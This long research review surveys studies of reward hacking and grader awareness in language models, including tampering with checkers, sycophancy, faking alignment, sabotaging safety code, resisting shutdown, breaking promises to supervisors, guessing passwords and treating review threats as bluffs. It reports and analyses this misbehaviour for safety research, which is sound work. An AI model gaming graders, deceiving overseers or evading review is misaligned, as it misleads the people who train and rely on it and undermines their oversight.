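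Nobody trained the model to edit its reward, though the environment made the relevant code easy to access. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the result as escalation: success at easier gaming makes later exploitation of the evaluator more likely. But the checklist stage had already rewarded the model for changing a file to make its work look better, so a general willingness to alter records would explain the tampering just as well as attention to the grader.

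Denison and colleagues then trained the model to stop gaming the early tasks. This reduced tampering but didn't eliminate it, so the model's flattery and tampering probably didn't depend entirely on one motive. The experiment also couldn't demonstrate the loop, because training didn't update the model in the last environment and so couldn't reinforce its rare successes there.

### Models that learned from examples

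Taylor and colleagues (2025) built *School of Reward Hacks*, the dataset of responses that game a stated metric, from more than a thousand conversations about short, harmless tasks. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) describes one task in which the score for a thank-you note depends on how many phrases like "grateful" it contains. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned four models to imitate the dataset's responses, so the models didn't discover the exploits themselves.

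The fine-tuned models hacked in new settings. They preferred graders who knew less about the subject, and when allowed to write their own reward functions, they wrote ones that returned the maximum reward. Their choice of grader is the best sign in this study that attention to the grader had spread, because keyword stuffing gives no practice at choosing one. But every training request spelled out the scoring rule, so the models practiced using information about the grader without having to look for it.

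GPT-4.1, the largest OpenAI model in the study, also changed in ways that had little to do with scores. It wrote fantasies about ruling as a dictator and tried to avoid being shut down. This looks more like a *persona*, a character the model has learned to play, than an interest in grading.

*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* used 8,993 tasks with prompts that describe how the reward is calculated. After fine-tuning on hacks that would do minor harm, models hacked much more often on tasks where the harm would be serious. This suggests they became more willing to cheat, since in both cases they were told how they would be scored.

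Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) examined the question in coding environments that the company used to train its own products. The researchers first told a model about some exploits, either in the prompt or through invented documents, and then trained it with reinforcement learning. The model learned to reward hack, and it also began to fake agreement with its developers' aims, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage code for safety research.

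None of this wider misbehavior earned reward in training, so a persona explains it better than a search for reward does. When researchers told the model in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable, it still learned to hack, but most of the wider misbehavior disappeared. This suggests that the misbehavior depended more on what the model took hacking to imply about itself than on its practice at exploiting graders.

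The persona effect is hard to reproduce with open models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models, and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. All four models could learn to hack when the prompt described the exploits, but only the two Olmo models learned to when the exploits were described only in the invented documents. In the runs that learned to hack from the documents, average misalignment was between about 6% and 13%, and much of it came from one test that gives the model a chance to frame a colleague.

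In two of the four models, training on the documents alone had raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning. Hu, Wright and colleagues had already found, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, that training on documents that discuss hacking without demonstrating it can raise or lower how often a model hacks. Part of the persona may therefore come from training on text about models that hack.

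Yudelson and Ivanov gave their models no such documents and let them discover the exploits. They saw almost no misbehavior beyond hacking, even when they tried to provoke it by condemning hacking in the strongest terms in the prompt while still rewarding it. Hacking dipped, then recovered, and the models' behavior on other tests barely changed. A commenter on their essay said that several earlier attempts to produce broad misalignment by rewarding hacks had failed and gone unpublished. If so, the published studies make the persona effect look more reliable than it is.

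A model's character and its coding tricks can also change separately. Khursheed and colleagues taught GPT-OSS-20b a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations, then rewarded it for hacking in coding environments. When they rewarded the original model for hacking in the same way, its hacking rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of unfamiliar coding tasks, but only slightly on tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*. The models that had learned the constitution also learned to hack in code, but hacked less than the original model on the *School of Reward Hacks* tasks. These effects are less even than a single general willingness to cheat would have produced.

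### Signs of a threshold

In some training runs, hacking seems to take off only after it reaches a certain level. In *Countdown-Code*, models could either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the files used to check it. Only two of eight models learned to tamper through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then took models that hadn't and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, which had cheated in 1.2% of them without being asked to. When reinforcement learning resumed, all but one of the models with seven or eight billion weights started tampering within 100 steps. Two of them peaked at tampering rates between 80% and 90%.

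In the feedback model, the examples would have pushed these networks past the threshold. But training will make a trick that scores better than honest work more frequent, however rare it is at first, so the examples may only have made the trick common enough to turn up. In smaller models, more examples of cheating led to earlier and usually more frequent tampering, with no clear jump, which fits either explanation.

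The kind of tampering favors the simpler explanation, that the examples taught a particular exploit. The researchers looked closely at one model that had seen the examples, and it nearly always overrode the checker. A model that had learned to tamper without examples changed the puzzle instead. However, *Countdown-Code* also found that the models went on to cheat in other ways on unfamiliar programming problems.

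EleutherAI had similar trouble getting hacking to start. Its researchers trained Qwen 3 models on coding problems with known exploits, trying many variations of reinforcement learning. Unless they told the models to look for exploits, the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all. In one run, the measure of hacking grew about five times more slowly than the reward. These models may have been below a threshold, or the exploits may just have been too rare in their attempts.

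### Exploits without attention to the grader

A model can find and repeat an exploit while paying little attention to what rewards it. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned a set of small grid puzzles into text. The prompts listed the possible moves but gave no goal or scoring rule, so the models had to discover any exploit themselves. Each relevant puzzle has an observed reward and a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted.

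In one puzzle, the agent can take a shortcut across a hazard, but a supervisor punishes it for doing so when present. Four language models that had not been trained on the puzzle took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present. An agent that attended to its grader would have gone around the hazard when the supervisor was present.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. These showed no gap between observed reward and hidden score at first, so reinforcement learning created it. On the supervisor puzzle, the largest model reached an observed reward of about 40, close to the estimated maximum, and a hidden score of about 25. An agent that kept getting punished could hardly have reached such a high observed reward, so this model may have begun to distinguish supervised attempts from unsupervised ones. Çağatan and Zhao instead interpret the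 result as the model settling on the exploit too early.

Another puzzle gives points for crossing arrow squares on a racetrack. The trained models learned to step back and forth over one arrow for about 22 points, although driving laps, as the designers intended, would have earned around 50 points of the same observed reward. A model that cared about its reward would have had good reason to try the laps, but the first exploit kept the models from exploring further. This is the opposite of the effect expected from the feedback loop. On the supervisor puzzle, prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit but didn't prevent it.

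Hacks can even spread to models that receive no further training. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used invented documents to describe the testing software to two open models, then trained the models to hack. They gave programs from these models to other coding agents as references for different tasks. With ten references, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted hacks in 85% of its attempts and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%.

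These tricks seem to spread mostly by copying. The one that spread best is a configuration file that resembles an ordinary test setup, while a cruder trick with no apparent purpose spread much less. But some agents adopted the hack only after their own program had failed the tests. With ten references to the configuration trick, GPT-5.5 adopted it in about 25% of the cases where its own program had failed. Trying a trick in response to failing the tests is closer to attending to the grader than copying is.

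Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues also work out when hacks would multiply along a chain of agents. Let x be the small share of hacks among the passing programs that agents hand on, and let each agent see k of them. An agent then sees a hack about kx of the time. If it adopts a hack it has seen with probability θ₁, and otherwise passes the tests honestly with probability u₀, the share changes by a factor of about

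$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}$$

If an agent sees five programs, adopts a single hack 10% of the time and solves 40% of the tasks honestly, the factor is 1.25 and hacks multiply. If it solves 80% of the tasks instead, the factor is 0.625 and they die out. Unlike the attention loop, this process has no minimum starting share, so a hack can grow from almost nothing when the factor is above 1.

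In one set of chains on hard tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced more and more hacks after the original source of the hack had left. The comments justifying the hack also became more common and more persuasive. So these agents passed on a particular exploit and an excuse for it. Their weights didn't change, so none of them acquired a lasting disposition. Developers could still create one by training a later model on the resulting code, as happened by accident with the cheating solutions in *Countdown-Code*.

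### What breaks the loop

In the feedback model, developers can stop attention to the grader from growing rapidly by reducing the reward it brings or increasing its downsides. The table starts from the earlier example with a threshold of 10%.

| Change | New value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patch half of the exploits | h = 0.25 | 20% |
| Penalize attempts that exploit the grader | c = 0.15 | 30% |
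| Split the exploits into ten kinds with no shared cues | h = 0.05 | 100%, so attention always dies out |

The last row assumes that the agent divides its practice equally among the ten kinds and that practice with one kind doesn't help with the others.

Patching works best when it is complete. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' study, preventing the hacks also prevented the wider misbehavior. When Beigi and colleagues patched only some exploits, their model moved to the remaining ones. An accurate reward can remove the incentive to attend to the grader without erasing what the model has learned. When Beigi and colleagues replaced the faulty tests with an accurate reward, hacking fell, but the model could still predict the faulty tests and explain their weaknesses, and it soon went back to hacking when the researchers restored those tests.

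In *Countdown-Code*, penalizing detected tampering by reducing its reward kept the tampering rate below 20% and let honest performance keep improving. Larger penalties also reduced cheating on two sets of unfamiliar programming problems, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on the other. Instructions not to tamper also suppressed it, but they badly hurt honest performance. Removing the cheating examples before training was most effective. It kept tampering near zero and gave the best honest performance.

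Tampering in that environment always required changing a file, so simply comparing files could catch it. Penalties would be riskier with a detector that caught only some exploits. An agent could earn more reward by learning which ones the detector missed, so a penalty meant to discourage attending to the grader would also increase the reward for doing so. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues found that a separate reviewing agent blocked most hacks, but most reviewers let more through when they could see that the program had passed the tests. Even the strictest reviewers rejected some genuine solutions.

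Developers have less control over how often exploits share cues, and the evidence is mixed. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues trained a model only on sycophantic answers, it hacked more on every other kind of task except choosing code and sorting email, which resembled the training least. That suggests a loop confined to similar tasks. But in the earlier experiment on sycophancy, padded answers and code gaming, Beigi and colleagues found that training on all three exploits together spread hacking more than training on any one of them. A real set of training environments probably has some exploits that share cues and many that don't, which would put it between the first and last rows of the table.

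## What has been observed while frontier models were trained?

Most of the experiments described so far used small models or exploits that researchers had planted. Developers can also observe a commercial model during training by saving checkpoints, giving each one the same tests and reading its reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published observations of this kind in which attention to the grader grew during at least one training run. In OpenAI's case, it grew even as successful exploits stayed rare.

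### Talk of graders in the run behind o3

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed part of the training of OpenAI's o3, when reinforcement learning rewarded the model for solving hard problems and safety training had not yet started. They tested checkpoints on difficult engineering tasks and on alignment tests, which give a model a chance to lie, cheat or hide its abilities.

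At an early checkpoint, the model wrote in 2% of its attempts at the alignment tests that its alignment might be being tested. This rate rose to 20.6% at a late checkpoint, although the model had not trained on alignment tests. The rate stayed at zero on the engineering tasks. Metagaming, which includes any reasoning about outside feedback or oversight, increased on both the alignment tests and the engineering tasks.

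The two percentages come from only an early and a late checkpoint of a larger run, as a speaker explains in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, so they can't show when the increase began or whether it was steady. Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed some individual tests more closely. In one, the model records readings that break a limit and can falsify them to avoid a penalty. Metagaming rose steadily in this test while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain why it mentioned oversight more often.

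The model's actions and vocabulary changed too. It increasingly searched its working environment for a grader it assumed was there. Early in the run, it rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later it used them more, and more often to mean something outside the story that was observing or scoring the model. The researchers found these terms only through extensive manual reading. A search for obvious words such as "grader" would have missed them.

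The model also used the word "Redwood" often, more than "OpenAI" across five of the alignment tests, usually in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. It presumably learned the name of Redwood Research from text, since solving engineering problems wouldn't teach it. Some of its ideas about oversight were therefore probably in place before this run, and the run made it use them more.

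Over the same period, the model became more likely to think about evaluation, but it did not get significantly better at telling test transcripts from real ones when the researchers asked it to. This looks more like the amplification described in *Physics of RL* than the assembly of something new.

The tendency also depended on the incentives. In one version of a test, the model learns that it is being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold will stop its developers from deploying it. In a second version, scoring below the same threshold stops deployment. Talk of evaluation rose significantly during training only in the first version. In the second, the model can just answer the questions as well as possible. It may have turned to reasoning about the grader mainly when it was unclear whether good answers would still score well.

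### How could it grow without exploits?

Schoen and Nitishinskaya observed that the rate of successful reward hacking in the training environments stayed very low throughout this part of the run. This counts somewhat against one version of gradual assembly, in which a concern with graders forms out of rewarded exploits, because we would expect exploits to become common first. There are at least three possible explanations for why they didn't.

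Thinking about the grader may help on honest tasks. A coding agent that thinks about what the hidden tests will check may remember to handle an empty list, which improves its program. The attempt scores well, and there is no exploit to detect. These honest gains could also start the feedback loop between attention to the grader and skill at satisfying it. If so, reward-seeking could still be built up gradually, starting from good working habits.

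Alternatively, talk of graders may accompany careful checking without contributing anything, and become more common only because careful attempts do. But this alone would require a very large change. If the model mentions an evaluation in 20.6% of its careful attempts and never in careless ones, careful attempts would have to go from about 10% of the total to all of them for the overall rate of mentions to rise from 2% to 20.6%. We might expect such a change to lengthen the reasoning, which didn't happen in the test with the falsified readings. However, shared weights make this explanation more plausible, because rewarding careful checking could directly strengthen related thoughts about being checked.

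The third possibility is that small gains went unnoticed. A language model used as a grader may give slightly higher scores for a certain tone, layout or well-placed caveat, which few people would count as a hack. Policy gradients can reinforce habits that earn even these small gains if the gains recur across enough attempts.

Control runs could separate these explanations. If thinking about the grader helps mainly because some tests are hidden, such thinking should increase less when developers show the model every test. If unnoticed gains are responsible, it should increase less when scripts replace graders that respond to style. If thinking about the grader only accompanies careful checking, the share of careful attempts that mention a grader should stay constant during training. OpenAI has published no such runs. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that verbalized metagaming increased in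 more recent runs, and that reasoning about reward also increased when safety-trained models received further capabilities training. These increases are unlikely to be an accident of one run, but the results don't identify which part of the training was responsible.

### What remained after safety training

OpenAI then gave o3 its safety training and released it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late checkpoint with the released model on several tests:

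| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting that a coding task is impossible | 62.1% to 58.3% | No figure given |
| Answering honestly when a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% to 54.5% | 1.7% to 10.8% |
| Recording readings that break a limit | 54.9% to 2.7% | 95.2% to 0.7% |

If safety training had weakened a single drive, metagaming should have declined in every test, but it more than doubled in the second. It fell steeply in the third, where the model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or may have stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. The researchers say they can't yet tell which explanation is right.

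The model could also have passed through safety training by working out what that training rewarded. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports that the checkpoint that entered safety training already reasoned explicitly about reward in environments built for a similar purpose. The exploration argument therefore did not apply at that stage.

In ordinary use, models rarely had such thoughts or rarely wrote them down. Reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations inside OpenAI with its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's turns.

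### Reading grader awareness from activations

*Grader awareness* is a model's representation that its output will be graded, whether or not the model says so. Anthropic reported measurements of unspoken grader awareness in the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes the models' abilities and risks. The measurements come from a version of Mythos 5 that differed from the released one in important ways.

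The researchers mainly used a natural language autoencoder, which describes in words a model's internal activity at one token. For each transcript from a coding environment, they chose 50 tokens at random and had a Claude model judge the descriptions. The judge classed awareness of a grader as *nominal* if the model merely assumed that a grader existed, and as *exploitative* if the model was considering how the grader would interpret its actions.

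Anthropic had already sorted its coding environments by the risk that a model could exploit a language-model grader. Awareness was considerably more common in the high-risk environments, and the exploitative kind occurred almost only there. Most awareness was nominal, and almost none of it appeared in the text. The card shows the exact rates only in charts.

Because these descriptions can be wrong, the researchers checked them another way. They recorded the model's activity as it read "The Assistant is writing code:" and again with words added about a training episode, grading or a judge. They used the differences as directions for grader awareness. Activity in the high-risk environments aligned more closely with these directions, especially in transcripts that the first method had flagged. However, the researchers didn't find grader awareness with sparse autoencoders, which break activity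 down into separate features. Anthropic suggests this may be because the concept is made of several parts. If so, descriptions that mention "the grader" in two different tasks may not be evidence that both depend on the same feature.

Both kinds of awareness increased over training, the nominal kind more. A monitor that searched only the model's written reasoning for references to nonexistent instructions also found an increase, but flagged far fewer episodes. All three increases occurred mainly in the high-risk environments. The comparison with the other environments is the nearest thing to a control in either company's data, and it suggests that exploitable graders encourage awareness. But the two groups also differed in their prompts and objectives, so the graders may not fully explain the difference.

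### What happened when researchers suppressed it

Anthropic also tested whether grader awareness affects what the model does. The researchers steered the model away from three of the directions, which means that they shifted its internal activity as it worked. They kept the shift small enough to leave the quality of its output nearly unchanged, then counted three habits in how it presented its code:

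- flagging minor decisions as judgment calls
- advertising its own good conduct
- declaring that it had followed the user's instructions

All three became less common, and so did high scores for behavior. The score fell most when the researchers used the direction most specific to exploiting a judge. The solutions themselves seemed to change little, though Anthropic didn't measure this.

These habits closely resemble the coding agent's habit of writing what a rater likes, and each is hard to call an exploit. Small gains of this sort could have gone unnoticed in o3's training. The drop in reward also suggests that these environments meet the requirement for the third step of the gradual route, which is that attempts score better when the common feature has more influence. Training would then tend to strengthen that influence, though so far the feature has only been shown to influence presentation.

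In a second experiment, the researchers made some training prompts look more like real use by rewriting the user's message and adding parts of the software that surrounds the model in deployment. The three habits and the reward fell again, but grader awareness fell only modestly. If awareness alone produced the habits, they should have fallen only modestly too. Anthropic concludes that other features of the training prompts also drive them. A polished caveat may therefore come partly from attention to the grader and partly from a habit that a familiar-looking prompt sets off.

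The model showed little grader awareness in transcripts from use inside the company. Anthropic saw no sign that grader awareness had made the model more misaligned, but it didn't test this directly. A direct test would require steering the model toward grader awareness and checking whether exploitation increases.

### A Claude model that started out aware

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, tracks how often this later model wrote about a grader that its prompt hadn't mentioned. The model already did so in most of its longer coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate stayed fairly constant rather than rising. The researchers analyzed long and short episodes separately because long ones contain more talk of graders and episode lengths shifted during training, so a change in length could otherwise have looked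 like a change in awareness.

The card doesn't explain where the early awareness came from. The model's training data extended to June 2026 and included public web pages and text written by other models, so it could have contained both discussions of AI training and examples of models thinking about graders. In *Countdown-Code*, a small share of cheating examples was enough to start tampering. The record of this model's reinforcement learning can't show how its concern with graders formed, because most of that happened earlier. The constant rate doesn't contradict the rise in Mythos 5, which was measured mainly for unspoken awareness in environments with exploitable graders.

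Successful cheating was again rare. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 earned reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes in a large family of coding environments, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Cheating here meant getting answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials.

By a rough calculation, successful cheating could add little reward. Suppose half the episodes involve grader awareness, all the successful cheating occurs in that half, and each success turns a reward of 0 into a reward of 1. Cheating then raises the average reward of the aware episodes by 0.12 percentage points. If thinking about the grader also made honest success one percentage point more likely, the honest gain would be about eight times as large. This favors the view that attention to graders raises reward mostly through honest work, but the classifier wouldn't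 have counted a summary written to please a judge as cheating.

Fragments of exploiting behavior were much more common than exploits that earned reward. In environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent Claude models, the classifier flagged attempts to cheat in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes for every model.

In a few of Mythos 5.1's training tasks, the model operated a computer through its screen and reached a login page without having been given a password. It earned reward for guessing common ones. In new tests built around the same situation, it tried to guess the login every time. Anthropic describes this as wide generalization, but every other production Claude model it tested did the same. Without a copy of Mythos 5.1 trained on repaired versions of these tasks, it isn't clear how much this training run added to the tendency to guess.

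### Thinking about a grader outside training

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) contains examples of unspoken grader awareness outside training. In one task, the model audited expenses and noticed that two overlapping rules would count the same receipt twice. It planned to include both charges and mention the overlap. At that point, the natural language autoencoder described the model's activity with phrases such as "maybe the grader is lenient", although the prompt had not mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total and did not mention the overlap.

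This might be the last step of the gradual route, in which attention to the grader steers behavior on a task that has no grader. But it is a single selected example, and the model could have represented a grader and still omitted the note out of carelessness.

The same card has evidence that Opus 5 can notice what a grader would reward and decline to act on it. Reviewers sampled 350 attempts at tests of cyber skills and AI research. In 16 of them, the model found a way to score more points but decided against it because doing so would game the test or miss the point of the task. Anthropic also found that in simulated conversations, Opus 5 reasoned about pleasing the grader significantly less than Claude Sonnet 5 did. Yet in coding environments chosen for high grader awareness, Opus 5 wrote about graders roughly as often as Mythos 5.1 did. How much a model appears to think about graders can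 therefore depend on the task.

A fall in such talk from one model to the next is also hard to interpret. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment evaluation in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. The newer model may think about evaluation less, or it may only write about it less, and Anthropic's results show that how much a model thinks about evaluation can differ greatly from how much it writes about it. It is also hard for outside evaluators to trace how the tendency developed. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the finished model's raw reasoning and to a variant without some safeguards, but it lists no checkpoints from earlier in training.

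### Reflexes or a flexible aim

The essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* interprets much of this behavior as a bundle of habits instilled by reward, which it distinguishes from the flexible pursuit of reward. The annoying habits that Redwood Research described, such as making work look more successful than it is, persist even when the user plainly dislikes them and the model acknowledges this. A habit would persist in this way, but an agent trying to satisfy the user, or even to fool a careless judge into thinking the user was satisfied, should change its approach.

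One of the researchers behind the metagaming study replied that evidence from several models counts against this reading, because the models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants. The essay's author accepted that they sometimes do, and said the argument was about how much depends on context. The remaining disagreement is over how often the flexible behavior appears outside training and whether it is a different kind of behavior from the reflexes.

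Another commenter suggested the difference could be one of degree. When a grader is simple, a model can guess what it rewards and optimize hard for that. When the prompts look realistic and the grader applies a complicated rubric, guessing is harder, and the easiest way to score well may be to do what the user wants. This would fit Anthropic's finding that awareness was concentrated in certain training environments and low in real use. It would also mean a model could pursue reward flexibly and still look helpful in most conversations.

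Counting how often a model thinks about graders doesn't measure how much it acts on those thoughts. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a more direct test, in which METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5 some tasks containing fake notes about the kind of evaluation or the desired behavior. GPT-5 refused more often when told in the notes that the evaluation concerned dangerous cyber capabilities or that refusal was the desired response. It rarely mentioned the notes' influence in its final answer.

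## How can one drive be told from a bundle of separate tricks?

METR planted notes about the evaluation in GPT-5's tasks and checked whether its behavior changed. Such tests are useful because a good set of habits and a general drive to seek reward can look identical until something about the grader changes.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose the coding agent reads the tests first, writes confident summaries and special-cases known inputs. These could be separate habits, or the agent could be seeking reward. It could also have picked up a general willingness to cheat, which is easy to mistake for reward-seeking. The three explanations make different predictions:

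| What changes | Separate habits | Reward-seeking | General willingness to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent meets a new kind of grader | Old habits continue, whether or not they score | Behavior shifts toward what this grader rewards | The agent cheats even if honest work scores better |
| The agent's belief about what the grader rewards | Little changes without more training | Behavior follows the new belief | Behavior changes only if the belief concerns chances to cheat |
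| One exploit stops earning reward | The other exploits stay as they were | The others continue while they pay, and the agent looks for a replacement | The others may weaken too |
| Exploit rates across many settings | Each depends on its own history of reward | All respond to beliefs about grading | All tend to rise and fall together |

Even if a single drive lies behind all the exploits, removing one need not weaken the rest (third row). A reward-seeker that learns that one exploit no longer brings reward has no reason to give up the others. If penalizing one exploit does weaken the others, the common cause may be a broader trait, like the shared internal directions behind different kinds of harmful advice.

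Exploit rates that rise together are also weak evidence of a single drive by themselves. A training run that rewards many exploits at once will make them all more common, even if they are unrelated.

Changing what the agent believes about the grader gives a cleaner comparison. A fixed habit of writing code in a certain style doesn't depend on what the agent thinks the grader likes, so a new belief shouldn't change it.

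### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The easiest way to change a model's belief is to state a new one in the prompt, but capable models often recognize this as a test. In transcripts that Højmark and colleagues selected as illustrations, one model sided with users over the grader because it thought graders would reward it for that. A model like that would appear to care about users while seeking reward.

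Their method, Contrastive Synthetic Document Finetuning, changes the belief through training instead. It works like this:

1. The researchers choose two options with no right answer, such as list comprehensions or ordinary loops in Python.
2. They describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader gives higher scores for comprehensions, while a rival authority, such as users, prefers loops.
3. A language model turns each authority's preference into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
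4. One copy of the model under study trains on both sets of documents, about 20 million tokens in all.
5. A second copy trains on documents with the two preferences swapped.
6. Both copies then do programming tasks that don't mention the preferences, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions.

The documents never show an AI acting on the preferences, because the copies might then just imitate it. The measure is the *grader gap*, which Højmark and colleagues define as

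$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here f is the feature (comprehensions), ¬f is its opposite (loops), G is the grader and D is the rival authority. The first term is the rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and the rival doesn't. If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor.

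The rival is included because early experiments gave the model only one authority's preference at a time, which left its motive unclear. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When its documents said that EU law favored comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and it wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that only wants to help users might follow a grader's preference because it assumes that users share it. Putting the users' and grader's preferences in conflict removes that explanation.

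A simplified calculation shows what the gap measures. Let b be the model's ordinary leaning toward comprehensions, in log-odds, g the pull of the grader's preference and d the pull of the rival's. The log-odds of a comprehension are b + g − d in the first copy and b − g + d in the second, so they differ by

$$2\,(g-d)$$

The model's ordinary leaning cancels out, so a fixed habit can't produce a gap. A gap of zero is harder to interpret, because the model may be ignoring both authorities, following both equally, or failing to recall the documents while it works.

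### What happened across the o3 run

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of o3 from before its safety training. They used four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. They tested three style choices: whether to use comprehensions, which quotation marks to use, and whether code should handle errors or stop at them. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover the six pairs of authorities, three style choices and both directions.

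Averaged over 14 coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew against all three rivals from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, while the gaps between the rivals changed much less. Either the grader's pull increased, or the pull of all three rivals fell by similar amounts. The first is more likely, because the researchers chose one of the rivals, the fictional law, expecting it to have little pull to lose.

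The increase was clear on short Python problems, but on a task that combines programming with an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

The researchers then tested a choice with more at stake. In this task, the model can finish its programming work only by using a tool that it has just promised a supervisor not to use. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

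| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A 78-point difference means the planted beliefs decided the outcome in at least 78% of the late checkpoint's attempts. A second test, in which the model can falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

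The late checkpoint's rate of 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents. It may already have assumed that graders reward finished tasks, so only the opposite belief changed its rate much. Both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise less often than the original had. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general.

A bundle of coding tricks doesn't explain these results well. Learning to special-case an input wouldn't lead a model to change its quotation marks, let alone keep a promise, when it learns what a grader rewards. But most of the evidence comes from short programming tasks, and all of it comes from a single training run.

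The late checkpoint could also have been better at using the documents. On ten of the tasks, the researchers looked at the fifth of attempts with the longest reasoning. The share that mentioned the planted preferences rose from about 1% at the earliest checkpoint to 11% at the latest. The gap still grew when they counted only attempts that recalled the preferences correctly, but very few of those attempts came from the earliest checkpoint.

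Alternatively, later checkpoints may have reasoned more about software in general and favored whichever authority seemed most related to it. The researchers suggest testing this with a conflict between the grader and Python's official style guide, but they haven't done so.

### Does the method find a drive that is known to be there?

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of GPT-OSS-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, every gap favored the authority that the version was trained to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points between the grader and users.

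The version that pleased users was less convincing, because on the other three sets of tasks it still leaned slightly toward the grader on average. The original model had favored the grader more strongly, so the method got the direction of change right. All three versions learned from a fairly small set of examples, which the researchers acknowledge may have taught them surface patterns rather than deep preferences.

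The models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack provided a separate check. The table gives their gaps for list comprehensions, in percentage points:

| Model | Average over three rivals, before and after hacking training | Against users only, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 33 to 86 | 29 to 83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 to 15 | 0 to 7 |

Redwood Research already had the impression that GPT-OSS learned to seek reward faster than Kimi and reasoned about it more openly, and the measurements match that impression. None of the exploits these models had learned appeared in the documents.

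A large grader gap is compatible with the uneven hacking that Yudelson and Ivanov observed, because the model could read the grader's preferences in the documents but had to discover them itself in the hacking environments.

If one disposition lies behind all three style choices, the gaps between authorities should correlate across them. For example, a model that strongly favors one authority over another on comprehensions should also strongly favor it on quotation marks. These correlations were close to 1 for the versions of GPT-OSS that had learned to please an authority or to hack, but each rests on only three pairs of authorities. For the original Kimi K2.5, the estimates were too uncertain to be useful.

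### Hints labeled reward, score and cost

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* tests the same run of o3 on a much simpler task. The user asks for one kind of number, and a hint elsewhere in the prompt indicates that an odd number would earn reward. The researchers measured how often the model followed the hint instead of the instruction.

The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3, regardless of how the researchers worded the instructions. During training, the model also became more likely to follow hints labeled "score" or "grade", but it didn't follow hints labeled "cost" or "loss". A reward-seeker should avoid a cost, while a model with a simple habit of doing whatever a conspicuous hint mentions would ignore the label, so this result counts against such a habit.

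The model also ignored hints labeled "evaluation". The researchers group this word with the negative labels, but a reward-seeker should want a good evaluation. The word may have been too vague, or the model may have responded to certain words more than to the general idea of being graded.

In another version, the researchers wrote the hint in an obscure and extremely hard-to-read programming language. The late checkpoint decoded the hint by reasoning alone and followed it. A habit triggered by the word "reward" couldn't have started until the hint was decoded, so something else must have prompted the decoding. But a habit of decoding strange text, followed by a habit of obeying reward fields, would produce the same result.

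Warnings in the prompt reduced the behavior but didn't stop it. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when warned that doing so would be misaligned, or that a human would review its reasoning if it disobeyed the user. In some of these cases, its reasoning led to the conclusion that the threat of review was a bluff.

### "We can't tell what it is"

One of the researchers on the toy-environment study wrote that people who saw o3's reasoning often called the model "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker", meaning that it wants a high score on the current task and has no plans beyond it. They found this fairly reassuring. The researcher thought the right interpretation was "we can't tell what it is", because a model might also seek reward as a means to a longer-term goal.

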